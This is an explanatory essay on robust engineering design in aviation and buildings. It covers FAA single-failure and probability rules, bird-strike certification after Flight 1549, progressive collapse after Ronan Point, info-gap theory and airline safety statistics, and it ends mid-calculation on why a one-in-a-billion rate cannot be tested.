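An airliner also depends on pumps, valves, computers and wires. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for manufacturers, designers assume that any single element, component or connection can fail during any one flight, "regardless of its probability". The design must ensure that no such failure is catastrophic, which the FAA defines as causing multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane.

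Suppose a jammed valve would bring the airplane down, and an engineer calculates that the valve will jam once in 10 billion flight hours. The design still fails the rule. The engineer has to add a second valve or some other way of doing the job, whether the true rate is one in 10 billion or one in 10 million.

The rule's main attraction is that it can cover causes nobody has listed, which matters because failure rates are hard to know. The FAA concedes that data on components are not usually precise enough for accurate estimates. A clean record is not conclusive either. The agency wrote in *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the previous version of the guidance, that evidence of a failure not yet having occurred may be extensive, "but it can never be enough".

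The designer still needs to list the parts and what happens without each one. Corrosion, a bad solder joint and a spilled drink can all stop the same computer, and the designer can treat them as one failure. This sometimes works even for parts that few people fully understand. The 2024 guidance gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind that can force a landing airplane into the ground. The software may be very complex, but its possible failures can be grouped into false alerts, misleading information and the loss of its predictions.

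However, a part can fail in worse ways than stopping. A computer may send a wrong command that looks right, and an intermittent short circuit may hide a fault from the device that monitors for it. The FAA warns that an analysis of only the most common ways a part fails can miss cases like these. The claim that many causes lead to few effects is weaker for a computer than for a metal panel, because a designer can overlook an effect as easily as a cause. In 1988 the agency said that nobody could feasibly assess the number or kinds of software errors that remain after testing. It now accepts strict control of the development process as a way to reduce errors in systems too complex to test exhaustively.

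The single-failure rule also covers failures that the rules on cracks miss. Even if a metal lever in the flight controls meets every requirement for damage tolerance, the FAA does not let the manufacturer conclude from this that the lever will never break, because it can break for reasons those requirements do not address. The FAA makes a few exceptions, such as the main structure of the landing gear.

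The rule that a failure must be considered "regardless of its probability" has exceptions. A manufacturer may disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it simply would not happen, but it may not use a probability calculation to make that case. The FAA may also accept a failure that is catastrophic only in extremely remote operating or environmental conditions. The FAA's definition of outside events includes bird strikes and lightning but excludes sabotage, and separate rules cover bombs.

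The FAA counts several failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent of one another. If the same maintenance mistake could disable two pumps, for example, losing both counts as one failure. The rule is strict as written, but it protects the airplane only if somebody notices what the two pumps have in common.

For some equipment, the FAA does not rely on probability estimates. A separate rule requires that a single brake failure no more than double the airplane's stopping distance. The agency explains that brakes can fail in circumstances too varied for any structured analysis to determine how often failures would happen or what the consequences would be. Similarly, it requires particular features or reliability demonstrations for evacuation equipment because too many different things can lead to an evacuation.

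### One in a billion

A design that survives any one failure can still be dangerous if two common failures together would destroy it. Designers cannot protect against every pair of failures, because a system with 10,000 parts has 10,000 single failures but about 50 million pairs. They therefore use probability to decide which pairs matter.

The FAA sets the acceptable probability according to how bad the result would be:

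| Severity | What it means | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the airplane | About 1 in a billion |

A design must pass both tests for every catastrophic failure. The valve that jams once in 10 billion hours meets the numerical target but fails the single-failure rule. Suppose instead that an airplane has two pumps, needs at least one of them, and each fails once in 10,000 hours. The airplane survives any single pump failure, but if the failures are independent, both pumps will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. That is ten times more often than the target allows, so the manufacturer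 needs better pumps or a third one.

The figure of one in a billion came from a rough budget. British regulators worked it out from the Concorde program of the 1960s, when they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of those accidents, which gave a limit of one in 10 million hours for all system failures together. Adding up the probability of every possible failure for each new design proved impractical. The regulators assumed instead that an airplane has no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the limit:

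1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Nobody had counted the 100 failure conditions, and an airplane with 300, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the overall budget. The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers since because it considers the safety of systems in service acceptable.

The agency does not treat the target as precise. It may accept a calculated rate up to three times the target as "on the order of" one in a billion. It also says that meeting the target is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. A billion flight hours is more than 114,000 years of continuous flight, which raises the separate question of whether anyone can verify so low a rate.

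The British regulators never meant the probability target to excuse a single point of failure, and the FAA does not use it that way either. Because the rule against single points of failure takes priority, a wrong probability cannot leave the airplane dependent on one part, though it can still let a dangerous pair of failures through.

### Failures that nobody notices

A backup pump, like a second load path, helps only if it works. If it broke a month ago and no warning light came on, the airplane takes off one failure away from disaster. Engineers call such an unnoticed fault a latent failure.

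The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule behind the new guidance, acknowledges that the agency certified airplanes with this problem under the earlier regulations. The FAA says some accidents and incidents happened partly because the design standards did too little to control latent failures. An advisory group recommended common criteria in 2010. European regulators adopted them in 2020, and the US rule took effect in September 2024.

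Manufacturers applying for approval of a new design must now eliminate significant latent failures as far as is practical, preferably by adding monitors that reveal them. Where they cannot, they must shorten the time for which the failure can stay hidden. One accepted way is to keep this product at or below 1/1,000:

failure rate × time between checks

If a backup pump fails once in 100,000 hours, mechanics or an automatic test must check it at least every 100 hours to keep the chance that it is already broken when the crew needs it to no more than about 1 in 1,000. To keep the chance of losing both pumps to one in a billion per hour, the main pump may fail no more than about once in a million hours. If the main pump fails ten times as often, the backup needs a check every 10 hours.

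As with cracks, the manufacturer limits how long a failed backup could go unnoticed. It still has to know the failure rate, and if the true rate is ten times higher than it assumed, so is the chance of flying with a failed backup.

The 2024 revision also brought engines and most other systems under the same criteria, because modern systems are so closely connected that separate sets of rules could leave a hazard uncovered. It made the maintenance checks from the analysis mandatory. Under the new guidance, designers who follow the FAA's method "must" assume any single failure, whereas the 1988 text used "should". But the new text requires only that a single failure not be catastrophic, while the old one added that it should not significantly reduce the crew's ability to cope. The guidance now handles those lesser effects through the probability limits in the table.

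### Birds and engine fragments

The rules for sudden structural damage leave the cause less open. According to eCFR, an airliner must be able to complete a flight after likely structural damage from any of four sources:

- a 4-pound bird
- a fan blade that escapes from an engine
- an engine failure that throws out debris
- the failure of other high-energy rotating machinery

The rule assumes that the airplane hits a 4-pound bird at the airplane's design cruising speed at sea level, or at 85 percent of that speed at 8,000 feet, whichever is worse. At 340 knots, the bird strikes with about 28 kilojoules of energy, roughly that of a 1.5-ton car moving at 14 miles per hour. The separate rule for tails uses an 8-pound bird, which would carry twice as much energy at the same speed.

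For the other three sources, the rule gives no size or speed for the debris, so the manufacturer has to work out which pieces an engine could throw, in which directions and how hard. These requirements name the cause and leave the manufacturer to analyze the damage, which is the reverse of the hole rule.

The bird rule covers another object only if that object does no more damage than the bird. At high speed a bird spreads out almost like a liquid, while a drone of the same weight has a hard motor and battery that can punch deeper. To know whether the rule covers drones, a designer has to compare the damage each does. The rule is also about one bird hitting the structure, so it does not cover a flock that stops both engines, as happened to US Airways Flight 1549 in 2009.

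After the impact, the damaged airplane does not have to be as strong as before. It must withstand the loads that engineers reasonably expect for the rest of that flight, without the usual safety factor of 1.5. Those expected loads take into account that the pilot may slow down, maneuver gently and avoid turbulence. This is a sensible way to save weight, since the airplane has to hold together only until it lands. But it makes the structure's survival depend on a forecast of the weather and of what the crew will do, and the crew may not know how badly the airplane is damaged.

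### Taking a column out of a building

Building engineers adopted a similar rule after a gas explosion. On May 16, 1968, a tenant on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a new 22-story apartment tower in east London, struck a match to light her stove and ignited gas that had leaked into the apartment. The explosion pushed out the concrete wall panels at the corner of the building, which had been holding up the floors above. Those floors fell, and their weight broke the floors below, one after another, down to the ground. Four people died, but the tenant survived.

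The explosion destroyed a few panels, and the whole corner of the tower then fell. Engineers call this a progressive collapse. Removing gas from such towers would have eliminated one cause, but a vehicle, a fire or a construction mistake can also destroy a support. British regulations therefore began to limit how far a collapse may spread from the initial damage.

The current guidance in England for most larger buildings lets designers test a structure without assuming an explosion. On paper, they remove one column or one length of load-bearing wall at a time, on every story, and check whether the rest of the building stands. Each removal may cause some floor to fall, but no more than 15 percent of the story's area or 100 square meters, whichever is smaller. On a story of 500 square meters, the limit is 75 square meters. Designers can often satisfy the guidance instead by tying the beams,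 floors and columns together so that the structure can bridge a gap.

If the building cannot do without a particular column, the designer may keep it as a key element and make it strong enough to withstand a pressure of 34 kilonewtons per square meter, applied from one direction at a time. A strong wind might produce about 1 kilonewton per square meter. On a wall 3 meters high and 4 meters wide, the required pressure adds up to 408 kilonewtons, the weight of about 42 metric tons.

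The figure of 34 kilopascals comes from estimates of the pressure at Ronan Point, so the key-element rule is still based on a particular cause, a gas explosion. The rule also demands much less of a thin column than of a wall, because the force depends on the area the pressure acts on. A column 3 meters high and 40 centimeters wide has to resist only about 41 kilonewtons, and a heavy truck could easily hit it harder. Checking that the building would stand without the column covers both the truck and the explosion. The airliner rules are stricter, since they almost never let a designer keep a single critical part in a system by making it stronger.

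The evidence that column removal works is encouraging but limited. Before the demolition of the Hotel San Diego, a six-story concrete building, the engineer Mehrdad Sasani and his colleagues measured what happened when explosives removed two neighboring outer columns at once. The building stood and sagged by only about a quarter of an inch. Solid walls filling the spaces in its frame probably helped, and the empty hotel weighed less than a full one would. The test shows that a real structure can carry the load in other ways after losing columns, but a single test cannot show how often buildings designed by this method would survive an accident. The rarity of progressive collapses is also weak evidence, because they were rare before the rules changed.

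Strong ties, the usual remedy, help a building bridge one missing column, but if the first damage is too large to bridge, the falling part can pull down the rest. In 2024 Nirvan Makoond and colleagues in Valencia tested an alternative on a full-size, two-story concrete building. They designed certain connections to hold after a small loss but to break before the columns did in a larger collapse. When they removed enough supports, part of the building fell, but the connections gave way, like the airliner's lavatory walls, which kept the rest of the building standing.

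## How much forecasting is left inside a robust design?

A robust design still depends on a forecast of how much damage will occur. Regulators who require an airplane to survive hitting an 8-pound bird expect heavier birds to hit rarely, and a designer who checks that a building will stand with one column missing expects few accidents to destroy three. This is probably the most serious objection to the case for robustness, because it applies even when the method works as intended.

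### The geese and the test bird

On January 15, 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, took off from LaGuardia Airport in New York and flew into a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet. Both engines lost almost all their thrust, and the crew landed the airplane on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived, five of them with serious injuries.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that each engine had taken in at least two geese weighing about 8 pounds each. Most of the air entering such an engine passes through the front fan and then around the core, where the engine compresses air and burns fuel. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report*, one goose went into each core and damaged it so badly that the pilots could not have restored thrust.

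Regulators had certified this type of engine in 1993. According to an NTSB presentation on the accident, the engine had to keep at least three quarters of its power in a test where a 2.5-pound bird went into the core. In another test, where a 4-pound bird hit the fan, it only had to shut down safely. A goose that entered the core weighed more than three times as much as the bird in the core test. The engines had no defect, and the FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* records that they also met a later bird rule that did not apply to them.

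The investigators did not conclude that engines should survive an 8-pound goose in the core. People in the industry and at the FAA had told them that such an engine would be too heavy and perform too poorly to be practical, and that the 2.5-pound test was already stringent. This evidence is fairly weak, because the conversations were informal and both groups had a stake in the answer. The investigators also considered a screen in front of the engine, but engineers at Honeywell and Boeing estimated that the screen and its supporting equipment would add at least 1,000 pounds per engine. Ice could also block the screen, and a screen that broke loose could do more damage than a bird.

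They did recommend a tougher test with the same bird. Testers ran the fan at full speed because a fast blade hits the bird hardest, and the test's designers had expected the blades to be the weak point. But a fast fan also throws more of the bird outward, which made the test relatively easy on the engine's core. The fans on Flight 1549 were turning at only about 80 percent of full speed, as is normal in a climb, so more of each goose could reach the core.

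The FAA adopted this change in *Medium Flocking Bird Test at Climb Condition* (2023), fourteen years after the accident. Manufacturers of new engines must now fire the bird into the core at 261 knots, with the fan at the lowest speed expected in a climb through 3,000 feet. The test bird is no heavier than before. An 8-pound goose at the speed of Flight 1549 would have more than twice the energy of a 2.5-pound bird in the new test.

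### Where the weight of the test bird comes from

After the accident, manufacturers and regulators studied about 11,300 cases of birds entering engines. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Bird Ingestion Working Group Report* (2012) estimates that 90 percent of these birds weigh 2.5 pounds or less. To cover 91 percent, the test bird would have to weigh 2.9 pounds, or 16 percent more. Because heavy birds are so uncommon, each further increase in test weight covers few additional strikes but requires a much stronger engine.

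For flocks of large birds, an earlier committee had started from a target of no more than one catastrophe in a billion flight hours and worked out which tests would achieve it. Because engines stay in service for decades, the committee also had to forecast how many large birds there would be. The working group compared some of those forecasts with what happened:

- For one class of large engine, the committee expected birds of 2.5 to 4 pounds to enter an engine 1.17 times per million flights by 2010. The observed rate was 0.43.
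- For a somewhat smaller class, it expected 0.40 and the observed rate was 0.55, a difference that could be due to chance.
- For the class that includes the A320's engines, birds of 2.5 to 8 pounds entered more than one engine 37 percent more often than expected. But an engine that took in such a bird lost power 21 percent less often than expected.

In the last case, one forecast was too pessimistic and the other too optimistic, and the two errors almost canceled out. Partly as a result, the estimated rate of catastrophe was 1.02 per billion hours, close to the target of 1. The forecast had been 0.94. The group considers its estimate cautious and expects newer engines to do better.

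The committee had also left power loss in the core out of its simulations because it thought broken fan blades were the main danger. On Flight 1549 the fan blades were not severely damaged, and the working group believes they could still have produced substantial thrust. Cabin fatigue was similarly left off the list of causes after the first Comet crash, although here the engineers left out a kind of damage instead of a cause.

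The working group rejected a core test with a large bird. It would have made the test bird 60 to 120 percent heavier and, in the group's view, required a big change in engine technology. The group judged that large birds in the core contributed little to the overall risk because the core takes up only about a tenth of the engine's inlet. That argument is reasonable, but the group was led by the industry that would have had to build the engines. Also, only about 18 percent of the strike records identified the bird well enough to estimate its weight credibly.

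Assumptions about damage can also go out of date. The NTSB reports that the number of Canada geese in North America rose from 1.2 million in 1970 to 5.5 million in 2008. Regulators raised the weight of the medium test bird for many engines from 1.5 to 2.5 pounds in 2000, and in 2007 they added a test with a bird of up to 5.5 pounds for the larger engines. Setting these tests still takes less forecasting than predicting strikes at each airport. Engineers need to know roughly how heavy birds are and how often engines take them in, and both change more slowly than the location of a flock.

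### How wrong can the estimate be?

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory for decisions in which nobody knows how wrong an estimate might be. He defines the robustness of a design as the largest error in the estimate at which the design is still guaranteed to meet its requirement.

Take the fitting that engineers expect to carry 100 and build to hold 150. If h is the size of the error as a fraction of the estimate, the largest load they need to consider is 100 × (1 + h). The fitting holds as long as

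100 × (1 + h) ≤ 150

so its robustness is h = 0.5. The estimate can be 50 percent too low before the fitting breaks, which is what a safety factor of 1.5 buys. The calculation doesn't include the probability of any load. It also gives no indication of whether a 50 percent error is likely.

If the fitting held exactly 100, its robustness would be zero, because the slightest underestimate would break it. More generally, Ben-Haim (2024) argues in *Vibration Suppression with Uncertain Load* that a design has no robustness for achieving exactly the performance its model predicts, so better predicted performance is not by itself a good reason to choose it.

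His example is a beam fixed at one end, which could represent a wing, a crane or a diving board. The beam must not bend past a certain angle when an uncertain load hits it. In simplified form, his result is

robustness = (largest angle allowed − angle predicted) ÷ sensitivity to errors in the load

The sensitivity is how much further the beam might bend for each unit of error. With made-up numbers, two designs might compare as follows:

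| Design | Angle predicted | Sensitivity | Robustness if 3° is allowed | Robustness if 5° is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2° | 4° | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| B | 3° | 1° | 0 | 2 |

Design A bends less if the estimate is right, so an engineer who minimized the predicted angle would pick it. But if a 5-degree bend is acceptable, B can tolerate an error more than twice as large as A can. Ben-Haim advises engineers to decide what performance is good enough and then choose the design that achieves it under the largest error, which here is B.

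The estimate still affects more than the size of the margin. In Ben-Haim's example, the estimated load lasts for a fixed time and then stops. A stiffer beam is more robust during that time, and a beam that absorbs more energy is more robust afterward. To choose between them or decide how to combine them, the engineer has to guess how long the load will last.

### Sniedovich's objection

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, argues that info-gap theory fails in the situations for which Ben-Haim intended it. In *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012) and other papers, he points out that the method searches outward from the estimate until it reaches a failure. If the estimate is very poor, the true value may lie far outside the region searched. He regards info-gap as an ordinary worst-case analysis of the neighborhood of a guess.

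Suppose engineers expect a machine to run at a speed of 100. Design A works at any speed from 60 to 140 and fails at all others. Design B works at any speed from 0 to 1,000 except between 130 and 135, where it shakes itself apart. A tolerates an error of 40 percent in the estimate and B tolerates 30 percent, so A counts as more robust by that measure. If the true speed could be anywhere up to 1,000, B is almost certainly the better choice.

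Ben-Haim replies that his method sets no limit on the error h, so a design with very high robustness can tolerate an estimate that is very wrong. He contrasts this with ordinary worst-case analysis, in which the planner has to say at the outset how bad things could get. In his lecture he describes the art of design as "Use the wrong model and data to make the right decision", and designers do have to start from some estimate, even a poor one.

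This answers only part of the objection. The search has no preset limit, but it stops at the first failure, so in the example it never gets past 130 and misses everything B can do at higher speeds. This doesn't matter in a simple question of strength, because a fitting that breaks at 151 will also break at anything more. It matters more for systems with many interacting parts, which can fail under a moderate disturbance and survive a larger one.

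Even for the fitting, someone has to decide whether a 50 percent tolerance is enough. The geese that struck Flight 1549 were 220 percent heavier than the 2.5-pound bird in the core test. A designer who had added a 50 percent margin to the test bird's weight would have prepared for only 3.75 pounds. Designers can use info-gap theory to compare how large an error each design survives, but they still have to judge which errors are plausible. That judgment is a kind of forecasting, though vaguer than assigning probabilities.

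### Firebreaks in the wrong place

Jean Carlson, a physicist, and John Doyle studied what happens when designers rely heavily on a forecast of disturbances. They called the result "highly optimized tolerance" in their 1999 paper of that name and illustrated it with a model forest.

The forest is a square grid, and each cell either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one cell. If it hits a tree, the fire spreads from neighbor to neighbor and burns every tree connected to the first. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterward.

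If a forester plants trees at random in the cells of a large grid, the yield rises with the number of trees until they fill about 59 percent of the cells. Beyond that, most trees belong to one connected mass, and a single spark can burn nearly all of it. A forester who knows where sparks tend to land can do much better by arranging the empty cells as firebreaks. The best layouts have small compartments where sparks are common and large ones where they are rare, so the forest can be dense and still lose little on average.

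Most fires in these layouts are small, but the occasional spark in a large compartment causes a huge one, so very large fires are much more common than they would be if fire sizes followed a bell curve. The forest is also very sensitive to changes in where sparks land and to design flaws, such as a tree growing in a firebreak.

A simpler example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a narrow strip of woodland covers 100 acres and the forester can afford four firebreaks. Nine sparks in ten land on the 20 acres at the western end. Evenly spaced firebreaks would make five compartments of 20 acres, and every fire would burn 20 acres. The forester could instead divide the western 20 acres into three compartments and the other 80 acres into two:

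average loss = 0.9 × 6.7 + 0.1 × 40 = 10 acres

This halves the average loss. Now suppose that a new road moves the sparks, and nine in ten land in the eastern part:

average loss = 0.1 × 6.7 + 0.9 × 40 = 36.7 acres

The evenly spaced firebreaks would still hold the loss to 20 acres. They are worse if the forecast is right and much better if it is wrong.

Carlson and Doyle's model shows that good design can produce this kind of fragility. The model assumes that the designer knows the probability of a spark at each place, has limited resources for protection, and wants to maximize the average yield. In *Optimal Design, Robustness, and Risk Aversion* (2002), Newman, Girvan and Farmer changed the designer's goal so that large losses counted more than in proportion to their size, and the largest fires became far less likely. The fragility in the model therefore comes largely from optimizing the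 average, and a designer can reduce it by accepting a lower average yield.

The philosopher Thomas Nickles argues more broadly, in *Dynamic Robustness and Design in Nature and Artifact*, that complex robustness moves fragility to a new place instead of removing it. Like Alderson and Doyle, he holds that it can also create new fragility, as an engine screen would if it broke loose. But a model forest shows only how this can happen, and many robust features of airplanes, such as a second locking device on a bolt, don't seem to have moved the danger anywhere worse.

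Rules based on assumed damage, such as the hole rule for floors, are less vulnerable than the model forest because designers have to meet them however rare the damage is. The bird tests are more like the forest, since regulators chose the bird weights from records of past strikes and aimed the largest flocking birds at the fan, where they expected the most trouble.

### What the margin costs

Designers cannot solve the problem simply by assuming much more damage. An airplane carries its extra strength on every flight, including the great majority on which nothing hits it. Some small jet engines place the core's entrance behind the fan hub, so birds pass around it. According to the NTSB, the same layout makes a large engine longer and heavier, so the airplane needs a stronger structure to carry it and burns more fuel. The airplane may also have to dive steeply to restart an engine that stops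 in flight.

The FAA estimated the benefits and costs of its new core test over 27 years. At a discount rate of 7 percent, the benefits were $73.7 million and the costs $64.0 million, so the rule would only have broken even if the benefits had been about 13 percent lower. At 3 percent, the benefits were $121.6 million and the costs $85.4 million. To estimate the benefits, the agency had to forecast how many accidents the test would prevent. That forecast helped to justify the rule, even though engines must pass the test however unlikely those accidents are.

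Avoiding birds may be cheaper than building engines to withstand them. The Aerospace Industries Association group argued that better bird detection, such as radar, would reduce the risk in direct proportion to the number of strikes it prevented. A new engine rule takes more than 20 years to take full effect because airlines keep flying older engines. But in 2010 detection was not yet a practical alternative. The accident board found that no available technology, regulation or procedure would have made a strike like the one on Flight 1549 less likely.

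Worst-case rules can also lead designers to reject good options. KUST Review describes a method from MIT and the University of Zurich that assigns probabilities to the range of ways each part of a machine might perform. A motor might usually last five hours, but sometimes four or six. When the researchers applied the method to drones, one battery arrangement that looked poor in worst-case models performed very well on average.

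Suppose one battery always lasts four hours, while another lasts six hours on 49 flights out of 50 and two hours on the other, for an average of about 5.9. Which is better depends on what happens when the battery runs out early. The second is better for a survey drone that can land in a field and try again tomorrow. For an aircraft carrying people on a three-hour flight over the sea, the average hardly matters, because one failure in 50 flights is far too many.

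Olivier de Weck, an engineer at MIT, and his colleagues looked for a middle way. De Weck observes that airplanes spend much of their lives with something broken, although engineers usually choose their shape assuming that everything works. *Aircraft engineered with failure in mind may last longer* (Chu, 2012) describes how de Weck's group drew up a branching list of ways a 12-seat, twin-engine turboprop could partly fail, then changed its shape in a flight simulator. If the rudder was faulty or an engine did not respond, a larger tail reduced a dangerous side-to-side rocking called a Dutch roll.

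An airplane can't change its tail in flight to suit the failure, so the group had to choose one shape. They considered how likely each partial failure was and designed for the most likely. Their work aims at robustness, but it uses a list of failures and estimates of their probability. Forecasting seems reasonable here because no shape is best in every damaged state, so the group had to trade one aspect of the airplane's handling against another. The results come from simulations of one airplane, so they show that shape can matter after a failure but not how many accidents the method would prevent.

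### Wildavsky on anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky considered when to prepare for particular dangers by comparing two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do harm. Resilience means coping with dangers after they appear and learning from them. Designing for an assumed damage is a broad form of anticipation. Skilled crews, spare money and rescue boats are sources of resilience because people can use them against many dangers, including ones nobody predicted.

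Wildavsky thought modern societies relied too much on anticipation. Most dangers people can imagine never occur, and money spent guarding against all of them is not available for the ones that do. Safeguards can also cause harm, and he gave the example of safety equipment that makes nuclear plants more complicated.

He favored anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Fatigue in a known part of an airplane meets both conditions. He favored resilience when both kinds of knowledge are poor. When people have only one of them, he recommended relying mostly on resilience, with some anticipation.

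Flight 1549 supports part of this view. Airbus had written the checklist for losing both engines assuming this would happen above 20,000 feet, where pilots have time to try restarting them. The crew had about three and a half minutes and completed roughly a third of the checklist. The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small backup engine that supplies electricity, long before he would have reached that step in the checklist. The NTSB considered this critical to the outcome. About 64 people then used rafts that the airplane did not have to carry on that route, and boats arrived quickly because they happened to be nearby.

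However, the crew could improvise only because the airplane was still controllable and stayed afloat long enough for people to get out, and both depended on earlier design work. Some of that work relied on doubtful forecasts. When regulators approved the A320 for landing on water, they assumed that pilots could touch down at a particular angle and a low rate of descent. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010) reports that pilots in a simulator managed this without engine power only once in 12 attempts, even though they knew the failure was coming. On the Hudson, the airplane came down faster than regulators had assumed, and the rear fuselage broke open.

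In *No-Failure Design and Disaster Recovery* (2014), Ben-Haim discusses the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima and recommends using both strategies. He starts from one major accident in an industrial democracy in 14,570 reactor-years of operation worldwide. With 432 reactors running, that rate implies a 3 percent chance of another each year, or about one every 33 years. A single event is a weak basis for a rate, and Ben-Haim thinks the true rate is probably higher, since three reactors at Fukushima were seriously damaged. He concludes that engineers should try to prevent every failure and that other people should prepare for one anyway. The two groups compete for money, and he says they must be independent but cooperate.

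Wildavsky's preference for resilience is most convincing when mistakes are small enough to survive and learn from. Hospitals, power companies and software firms can often recover from a failure and change their methods before the next one. Resilience also requires time and resources. The crew of Flight 1549 had a few minutes, working controls and a river to land on. If a wing breaks off at 30,000 feet, the crew can't recover. Engineers therefore have to rely on anticipation for an airplane's main structure, even if their forecast of the worst load is poor.

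## Is robust design the reason flying is safe?

Robust design is probably one of the main reasons flying is safe, but nobody has shown how much of the safety record it accounts for. As flying became safer, investigators traced crashes to their causes, airlines changed how they trained crews, air traffic control improved, and manufacturers kept building much the same kind of airplane. All of these should reduce accidents, and they happened together, so accident statistics can't easily separate their effects.

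### The record

In *Book Review* (2017), John Downer, a sociologist who studies technology, reports 51 fatal commercial airplane accidents in 1929, roughly one per million miles flown. Airlines had one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016, according to Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* (2026). If an average flight covers 1,000 miles, airlines now fly more than 5,000 times as far per fatal accident as they did in 1929.

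Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT, measures safety by how many passengers board a flight for each one who dies. His figures come from MIT News' *Study* and, for the three decades from 1978 to 2007, from a shorter notice by MIT News:

| Period | Boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
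| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39, slightly faster than halving every decade. No single invention or rule seems likely to have produced such a steady decline.

Individual years vary a lot. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, lists 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Most of them killed nobody, because IATA also counts accidents that only cause expensive damage, such as a tail scraping the runway. Eight killed a total of 394 people on board, compared with one fatal accident and 72 deaths in 2023.

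IATA classified only three of the 394 deaths in 2025 as in-flight damage, all crew members of a UPS cargo plane. Another 64 people died in a collision near Washington, and 48 died when an airplane flew into the ground while its pilots still had control. IATA put the remaining 279 deaths, including those of 241 people aboard an Air India Boeing 787, in a catch-all category that it uses mostly when it lacks information.

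Deaths from damage in flight were rare in 2025. Robust design could explain this, but so could mechanics finding most damage before takeoff, or serious damage seldom happening.

### Other changes over the same period

Some of the most successful safety measures helped pilots avoid accidents without making airplanes better able to survive damage. In 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, and the FAA then required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. In 1978 a crew in Portland, Oregon, ran out of fuel while working on a landing gear problem, and airlines began training junior pilots to speak up and captains to listen. After two aircraft collided over a Los Angeles suburb in 1986, airliners had to carry equipment that detects other aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend.

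Each of these measures addresses a specific kind of crash that investigators had identified. This is close to forecasting failures, although the list of failures comes from past accidents instead of imagination. It works well in aviation because the same few kinds of accident used to recur and airlines everywhere can adopt the same remedy. But it depends on investigations being finished, and according to IATA, only 127 of the 203 accidents in 2019–2023 (63 percent) have a published final report.

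Differences between regions also suggest that design is only part of the explanation. In 2021–2025, African airlines' jets had 5.37 accidents per million flights, compared with 0.14 for North Asian airlines' jets. Manufacturers sell the same models in both regions, so most of the gap must come from something other than design, such as maintenance, training, runways, air traffic control or the age of the airplanes. The African figure is based on few flights, and the annual rate fell from 13.10 in 2024 to 3.59 in 2025.

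This comparison can explain why some airlines do better than others, but not why even the worst rates are so low. Robust design could be protecting all the airlines equally. Over those five years, IATA recorded a fatality risk of zero on board African jets, despite their high accident rate. That is consistent with airplanes protecting people when something goes wrong, but with so few flights it could easily be luck.

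Air traffic control matters most for preventing accidents that no airframe could survive. The 2025 collision near Washington between a regional jet and an Army helicopter killed all 67 people on the two aircraft. A review by the US National Academies found that the FAA and the Army had done too little beforehand about recurring collision risks there, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026).

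People disagree about whether this crash was part of a decline in safety. James Fallows argued in *The New York Times Magazine* that the foundations of the US safety record may be weakening, and the NTSB publicly objected to the article. Daleo points out in *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* that civil aviation accidents fell from about 6.6 per 100,000 flight hours in 2010 to 4.5 in 2024. But those figures include private flying, which has far more accidents than the airlines do, so they don't show whether airline safety has declined.

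### Qantas Flight 32

The best evidence for robust design comes from airplanes that survived more damage than their designers had planned for. On November 4, 2010, a Qantas Airbus A380 with 469 people on board was climbing out of Singapore when a turbine disk in one of its four engines burst. Pieces of the disk tore through the left wing and cut hundreds of wires.

The crew lost one of the airplane's two main hydraulic systems, the movable panels on the front of the wings, part of the braking system and the ability to dump fuel. Fuel leaked from the wing. The other three engines kept running, although their controls were degraded, and enough of the flight controls still worked for the pilots to steer. The landing gear came down under its own weight. After almost two hours in the air, the crew landed at Singapore, and nobody was hurt. Firefighters took about three hours to stop one engine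 that would not shut down.

Airbus had planned for an engine to throw out debris, as the rules require, but Australian investigators found that the damage exceeded what the company had modeled. The airplane survived because it had backups for several functions, and most of them did not depend on how the primary system had failed. For example, gravity lowers the landing gear whether a disk fragment, a leak or a bad valve has disabled the hydraulics.

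Other things helped too. Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit because two senior captains were there to carry out checks. The weather was good. Singapore's runway is 4 kilometers long, and the crew used most of it.

Qantas 32 is famous because it landed safely after damage its designers had not prepared for, but the Turkish Airlines DC-10 that crashed near Paris in 1974 had also suffered such damage. To measure how much robust design helps, researchers would need a list of every flight with damage of this kind, including minor cases that never made the news, and the share that landed safely. Ideally, they would also compare airplanes designed in some other way. A few dramatic landings can't provide this evidence, but they can show how a particular airplane survived. On Qantas 32, it is fairly clear which backup parts saved the airplane.

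### Why nobody can test for one in a billion

To reach the billion flight hours in the regulators' target for catastrophic failures, one airplane would have to fly day and night for a very long time:

1,000,000,000 hours ÷ 8,766 hours per year ≈ 114,000 years

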